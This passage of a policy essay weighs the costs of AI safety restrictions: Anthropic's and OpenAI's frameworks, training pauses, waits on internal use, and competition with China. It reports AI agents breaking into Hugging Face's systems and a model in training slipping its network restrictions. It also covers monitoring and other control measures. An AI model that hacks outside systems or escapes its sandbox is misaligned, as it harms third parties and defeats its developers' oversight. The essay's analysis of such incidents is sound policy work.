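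Anthropic gave further reasons in its post: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards that the old framework implied might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND, a research organisation, considers SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". A developer that promised to halt until it met such a standard would have to halt indefinitely. This seems a better reason for changing the old commitment than the argument about pace, since it applies even if no rival is close behind.

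At the Automated R&D threshold, Anthropic's own plans now include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, checks on its models' alignment, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry but won't promise to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its own employees nor even well-resourced attackers can use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals.

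Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has a model beyond the research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it were two months ahead, the delay could last at most two months. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then wait until it can match their precautions. Because those competitors will already have taken similar precautions, Anthropic should not fall far behind.

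Anthropic may also continue because its models add little to the risk that other companies already create. If this is a major reason for the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

### What critics say about conditional promises

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, objects to promises that depend on rivals. The blogger had written that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did so "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. The objection works against Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, since a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. It works less well against the promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead, because that promise doesn't require competitors to do anything.

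Outside those two situations, Anthropic relies on its own judgement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. TheZvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would notice this and then stop. The criticism is fair, particularly as Anthropic admits that its thresholds are ambiguous. A firm promise to halt reduces the need to trust the company's judgement when stopping would be most expensive.

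80,000 Hours accepts that no company wants to slow down first, but treats this as a reason not to rely on companies' own rules. Anthropic largely agrees. Its framework recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The remaining dispute is over how much a company should promise until someone has that power.

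### Did the old promise ever cost a training run?

The old promise doesn't seem to have stopped any training. Version 3.0 says that the situation it warns about, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic's review of the framework's first two and a half years doesn't mention a halted training run either. The effects it describes are stronger safeguards, especially classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025 and says they had "reasonable costs".

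Those burdens fell mainly on deployment. Anthropic therefore replaced the promise because of the burdens it might impose later. That isn't unreasonable, since the more demanding thresholds lay ahead, but the old framework provides no evidence of how far a company falls behind by halting.

Anthropic has since accepted longer delays than any known to have resulted from the old promise. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay applied to the model's release, so Anthropic already had the model and could keep working on its next one.

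### When OpenAI stopped training

The clearest example of a threshold interrupting training involves OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Its framework requires a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, as it does for Critical self-improvement.

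OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. Smaller training runs continued. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

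OpenAI gives both the threshold and the break-in as reasons for this delay, so it is impossible to tell how much of it the threshold caused. The halt was also less complete than the framework's wording suggests. Still, OpenAI did interrupt expensive training, and says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI later released the model with stronger safeguards.

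Some of the costs continued after the pause. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, including when the company's own staff use it. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, so if total computing is fixed, about 83% (1/1.2) remains for the work. In ordinary use, switching off the monitoring would recover the rest. In a training run, the developer has to buy more computing or train the model less.

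OpenAI's second interruption came after a research model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI statement of 18 November. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Together with the earlier two weeks, that makes 25 days of interruptions between July and early October, although the two interruptions didn't cover exactly the same work.

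According to the same report, OpenAI no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet. This could make the models slightly worse at using real websites, because they never practise on them. OpenAI can probably avoid most of this loss by building copies of websites for practice, but no one has published measurements of what remains.

### What Anthropic gave up in November 2026

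Anthropic announced three restraints on 30 November 2026, which Amodei presented as voluntary first steps towards the laws he wants. No threshold in the company's framework required them.

The first restraint delays pretraining of the next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and that the delay would last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

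UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers who used to improve the models' capabilities have moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. These moves may also slow Anthropic's progress, possibly for much longer than six weeks.

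Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This delays revenue but slows research very little, since staff can still use an unreleased model. The immediate loss of revenue may also be small, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, according to Tech Trenches.

The third restraint is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt.

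The blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check any of this, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, and it decides which research counts as capabilities work. Some delay probably did happen, since Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, and a company that lies in a prospectus risks legal trouble. Investors did not seem worried. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though funds that track a share index also had to buy them that day.

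### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only days

A company's delay can be much longer than the delay it causes in the arrival of dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is interested in the second delay, and its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or in the world, reach a given level of capability.

In an invented example, a six-week delay to pretraining could postpone a dangerous capability by only a few days on average. Suppose larger pretraining runs account for a fifth of Anthropic's progress, and research that continues during the delay accounts for the rest. A 42-day delay to pretraining then sets the company back by 42 × 0.2 = 8.4 days. Suppose also that Anthropic would be the first to reach the capability in one case out of three, and that in the other cases a rival reaches it first, on the same day as it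 would have without the delay. The delay then postpones the capability's first appearance by an average of 8.4/3 = 2.8 days.

If the real proportions were similar, the delay would directly gain little time, though better security and alignment might still make the next model safer. A setback of 8.4 days wouldn't be ruinous for Anthropic's research either. But if the next model reaches customers six weeks late, the company loses six weeks of revenue from it, even if its research catches up quickly.

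### Why limits on internal use will cost more

A developer's staff use its newest model to help build the next one, so a limit on internal use can slow all later progress. How much it does so depends on how useful the model is. Let w be the length of a wait in days, and let g be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. While they wait, staff complete work that would have taken w/g days with the new model. The time lost is therefore

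w − w/g = w(1 − 1/g).

The table gives the loss in days for three invented values of g.

| Wait | g = 1.1 | g = 1.5 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 60 days | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 days | 8.2 | 30 | 60 |

We can make a rough guess at g today from METR's estimate. If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in a year entirely because of AI, and four successive models contributed equally, each made research about 1.19 times faster (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). A 14-day wait would set Anthropic's research back by about 2.2 days per model. The true figure is probably lower, since METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

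Amodei wants Congress to make the voluntary wait a legal requirement for every frontier developer, lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, but Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

On the same rough assumptions, a legal wait would now lose each developer 9.5 to 14 days of research per model. Developers would lose far more if AI did nearly all the research, which is the situation the rule is meant for. Suppose that each generation of models could build the next in four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, and that people could make little progress without the newest model. Developers would then produce 13 generations a year with no wait, about four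 with a 60-day wait and about three with a 90-day wait.

The case for accepting that loss depends partly on how close the situation is. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan warn that slower progress could also delay new medicines and other large benefits. They favour preparing now for a possible slowdown, through measures that would do little harm if the danger is exaggerated. Companies already rely heavily on their own models. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of its two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

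Lasting limits on internal use also hold a developer back more as its staff rely more on AI. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include dividing up access to internal systems, monitoring what models do there, and restricting what even the chief executive can do with them. These measures restrict how a model is deployed, but lifting them would not recover the research a less restricted model would already have done, so the next model would arrive later.

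## Do arguments about competition name the costs these proposals impose?

Critics often object to AI restrictions without saying which proposal they mean. Four arguments recur: an unrestricted rival will build the better model, customers will switch to it, China will overtake a country that restricts its developers, and rules will protect companies that are already large. These arguments assume different losses, so one can be a strong objection to a proposal while another barely applies.

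### Rivals that don't hold back

As 80,000 Hours presents the argument about rivals, each week that a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. This is a delay cost, the kind imposed by halts and waits under autonomy thresholds and by laws that require approval before release. A three-month delay is a fixed setback, but it grows if the company also loses the money and people it needs for its next model.

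Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months in 2026 and gave up part of its lead, but the setback doesn't seem to have grown. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was still at the top of a widely used index of public models. Anthropic started with a lead, though, and a company in third place might not recover so easily.

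The argument can also assume a training cost, if the rival trains its model using methods the restriction forbids. This applies to Scientist AI and to a training-restricted tool, but not to human oversight laws, which don't restrict training. The loss could be large. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI cites an industry estimate that post-training would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Post-training includes more than rewards for results, but companies probably wouldn't use so much computing on it if they could skip it with little loss in performance.

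Amodei replies that competition can spread safety practices too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. TheZvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Recruitment probably spreads some restrictions better than others, since a recruit is more likely to choose a company for its careful testing than for having a weaker model.

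### Customers who can switch

The argument about losing customers assumes a deployment cost, or a higher price for the same work. Gwern's case for agents over tools is one version. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers a more general version, in which a company that bears a large alignment tax loses business to a cheaper competitor that doesn't. The argument is relevant to proposals for advice-only AI, divided services, guardrails and rules that require people to approve an agent's actions.

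Customers do switch models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese news report, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models' share of companies' token use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. But share of use can differ greatly from share of revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' services, took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That figure is about a year older than the 63% figure, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the two are compatible with customers moving cheap, routine work to Chinese models while still paying for the best model where quality matters.

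According to the forum post, the objection assumes that a developer pays the tax on every action, when the developer could instead reserve expensive, specialised agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a safer agent costs ten times as much to run, using it for every task multiplies the bill by ten, while using it for 1% of tasks raises the bill by 9%. However, the developer would have to recognise the risky tasks in advance, which is difficult.

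Some customers need exactly what a restriction removes. When Hugging Face came under attack in July 2026, it tried to use closed frontier models in its defence. According to @IT, the models' guardrails blocked its requests, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A customer in that situation needs another supplier immediately and doesn't weigh a small loss of performance against the trouble of switching.

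### Converting a cost into months

How much a loss matters depends partly on how far behind the nearest competitor is. Most estimates of that distance are in months, so it helps to convert other costs into months too. If developers can do the same thing r times more cheaply each year, a restriction that multiplies its cost by m sets them back by

12 × ln(m)/ln(r) months.

For training, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated r at about 6. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

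C = k ln(F) + b,

where F is the amount of training computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. At that rate, a restriction that doubles the training computation costs 12 × ln(2)/ln(6) = 4.6 months of algorithmic progress.

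But rivals also improve by using more computation. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total. Doubling the computation adds 0.168 × ln(2) = 0.116 units, which the best models gained in about 2.5 months. Better algorithms alone would take 4.6 months to make up for the restriction, but a developer that couldn't buy the extra computation would be only about 2.5 months behind its rivals. The shorter figure is the relevant one to compare with the gap between the developer and a competitor.

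These results are very uncertain. Estimates of r range from 1 to 50. At 50, better algorithms would make up for a doubling in 2.1 months, and at 1 they never would.

Running costs fall faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year, so a restriction that doubled running costs would offset 3.2 months of that decline. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so a doubling would offset 1.9 months of decline for the newest abilities and 5.4 months for two-year-old ones.

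The table converts some of the running costs from earlier sections, using the 13-fold rate.

| Source of the extra cost | Cost multiplied by | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning alone, instead of choosing when to call tools | 1.83 | 2.8 |
| A centralised team of agents instead of one agent | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Eight attempts by a model never rewarded for results, instead of one attempt by a model that was | 8 | 9.7 |

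A lag of this kind lasts as long as the restriction, but it doesn't grow. Falling prices help the developer and its rivals equally, so a developer whose system costs twice as much to run is 3.2 months behind this year and, at the same rate of progress, will be 3.2 months behind next year. A restriction that slows research is more serious because the lag grows. If limits on internal use make a developer's research 10% slower, the developer is 1.2 months behind after one year and 2.4 months behind after two.

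The conversion also depends on how fast the field is moving. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. If the whole field has accelerated that much, needing twice the training computation now puts a developer only a little over a month behind, but a company that waits six weeks misses twice as much progress as before.

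Some costs can't be converted into months of delay. No fall in prices would have helped Hugging Face when a model refused to answer. If a restricted system can't do a task at all, its developer can't compete on that task until the restriction ends or changes.

Staff time is another poor fit. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person's approval, and expected the total price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Wages don't fall that fast, so as the AI's part of a job gets cheaper, a rule requiring human approval accounts for a growing share of the job's cost.

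### How far behind are the followers?

Most published estimates compare the best closed models, which are mostly American, with the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), for example, Epoch AI takes the best open model released by each day and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The gap is the time since that date, averaged over several months.

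Other estimates use different tests or models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports one by CAISI, its American counterpart. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who measures the gap on the day each open model's weights appear.

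| Estimate | Models that follow | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, late 2025 | Other leading developers | Probably a few |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open models | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open models | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
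| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open models | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release | 2.1 |

Raschka's figure is low partly because a follower is closest to the leaders on the day it releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The larger gaps on private tests suggest that developers have tuned some models to the public tests. The leaders may also be more capable than their public models suggest because, as TheZvi stresses, AI companies have unreleased models stronger than anything they sell.

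A leading American company is so close to its domestic rivals that it could lose first place if it had to double its training computation. American companies as a group are further ahead of Chinese developers. A six-month lead corresponds to roughly a fivefold difference in training computation, so they could all accept a doubling and stay ahead on every estimate in the table except Raschka's. Requiring eight attempts where one used to be enough would use up most or all of the lead.

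### Would restrictions let China overtake?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the best-known version of the argument about China. In July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a web programming ranking, he warned that the United States could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A month later he said of a plan to test models before release, "China's gonna win if we do this." Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing the plan to American drug and aviation regulators, which he says take years to approve new products.

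Although he supports slowing down, Amodei has given a more precise version of this argument. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He thus names a delay cost and provides a way to test for it by checking whether the delay is shorter than the lead.

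The test applies to halts in training, delays before internal use, and requirements for government approval of training or internal use. It applies less to a delay in public release, because the developer already has the model and can use it to build the next one. It hardly applies to the EU's oversight rules, which restrict how companies use certain systems and also cover Chinese systems sold in the EU.

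A 60-day review is shorter than every gap in the table, though only slightly shorter than Raschka's estimate. But if a law imposed a 60-day halt on research and also doubled the training computation a developer needed, the total setback would be about 4.5 months, which is longer than some of the estimates. A halt with no end date fails the test however long the lead is.

Qian objects that nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington, none had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. In that case the argument rules out restrictions permanently, regardless of how much they reduce performance. Qian also questions several reasons for expecting China to surge ahead. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much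 electricity as the United States, but its developers lack enough advanced chips to use it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

This is a good answer to the claim that any restriction would give China the lead. But Amodei's limit still applies, since Chinese developers are only months behind even with a shortage of chips.

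### Which companies can afford the rules?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He called the plan for testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues. That comparison identifies delay as a cost of testing, while the accusation of capture is mainly about money.

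Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the financial argument well. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a startup can't. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The article contrasts this with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and so would be a burden for Anthropic too.

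This objection applies best to laws that require documents, audits or approval. It also applies to some extent to Scientist AI, because rewriting an enormous body of training text is a fixed cost that only a rich developer could pay. It hardly applies to a simple rule that an AI may advise but not act.

A law's effect on competition depends largely on which companies it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, which exempts most startups. Townhall argues that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and keep startups out, but a high threshold would instead affect challengers large enough to reach it. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed, but reports that it made over $60 billion in profit last year, so the price of an audit would hardly stop it. A requirement to be able to shut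 down every copy of a model would be a bigger problem for any company that lets people download its weights.

In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that the effect of regulation depends on its contents, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take the danger of harmful regulation seriously without rejecting regulation. Two of their five criteria for a good policy are that it should not systematically disadvantage cautious developers and countries, and that it should not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

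Sacks weakened his argument about delay when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, in a September 2026 post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. A voluntary delay gives up as much of the lead over China as a compulsory delay of the same length. His remaining objections are to government control and to making companies behind the frontier share the burden.

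### Losses that a restriction prevents

Sacks also concedes in his post that, after the Hugging Face break-in, it is good business for AI companies to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability". The raw power they give up is a gross cost. The net cost is the gross cost minus the losses that the restriction prevents, and it can be negative.

A restriction can save a developer time if it prevents a longer interruption. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If a restriction delayed every model by three days but prevented a 14-day interruption for one model in four, it would save an average of 3.5 days per model. The developer would gain an average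 of half a day per model, even before counting legal costs and lost customers.

It is less clear which restriction would have prevented this incident. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces such behaviour partly to training by trial and error, which makes a model act as if it were pursuing whatever training rewarded. He expects the behaviour to worsen as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. If he is right, the prevented losses count in favour of Scientist AI and help to offset its large training cost. But if stronger isolation of test systems would have stopped the agents, those losses count equally in favour of a much cheaper restriction. Bengio presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses, and one incident isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

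As with approvals, a developer may ignore losses that fall on others, such as Hugging Face. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for these losses, but only up to what the company has, and the worst accidents might cost far more.

Restrictions can also cause losses during an incident. The guardrails that blocked Hugging Face's requests presumably handled a defender's questions the same way as an attacker's. The July attack is therefore evidence for restricting agents during tests, but also against guardrails that can't recognise legitimate users.

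### When every competitor has to comply

A restriction puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals all have to accept it too. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, quevivasbien summarises a model of such competition, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. In the model, each competitor divides its spending between safety, which affects the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes.

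A simpler example shows what a shared rule changes. Suppose two companies divide a market in proportion to their systems' performance.

| Situation | Performance of A and B | A's share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 and 100 | 50% |
| Only A restricted | 80 and 100 | 44% |
| Both restricted | 80 and 80 | 50% |

When the rule applies to both companies, A regains its market share, but its system still scores 80. A's absolute performance loss is unchanged, and B now has the same loss. Neither company offers a system that scores 100, so some customers will do the work themselves or leave it undone, and the whole market may shrink.

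A shared rule therefore addresses the arguments about rivals and switching customers, at least among the companies it binds. It doesn't address objections that don't depend on competition, such as Fist and Khan's warning that slower progress could delay new medicines. A shared rule also burdens some developers more than others. An audit is a greater burden for a small company, and a limit on outcome-based reinforcement learning is a greater burden for whichever developer uses that method best.

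A rule answers the argument about China only if it binds China too. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with checks to prevent cheating. The article's writer doubts that world leaders would cooperate that well, but thinks existing models could support years of innovation and economic growth. If so, the absolute cost of a shared pause would be smaller than it first appears, because companies could keep finding uses for the models they have.

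Developers may most need a shared rule when it is hardest to agree on one. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, defines the safety tax as the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capabilities, and treats it as changing as a technology becomes more capable. Some problems need a large investment once, in a solution that developers can then reuse with little further investment, while others need constant work. Cotton-Barratt suggests that coordination is hardest if the tax rises suddenly to a high peak and stays high for a long time. Developers should find it fairly easy to agree on a tax that never exceeds 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if safety ever required a thousand times as much investment as capabilities.

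For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The small losses researchers measure today may therefore be a poor guide to the losses at that point. Autonomy thresholds fit his description of a sudden rise especially well, because they require little until a model crosses them and may then require a halt. A company that halted alone would give up the most valuable months of the race. Anthropic wanted to avoid that situation when it made its promise to pause depend on its rivals.
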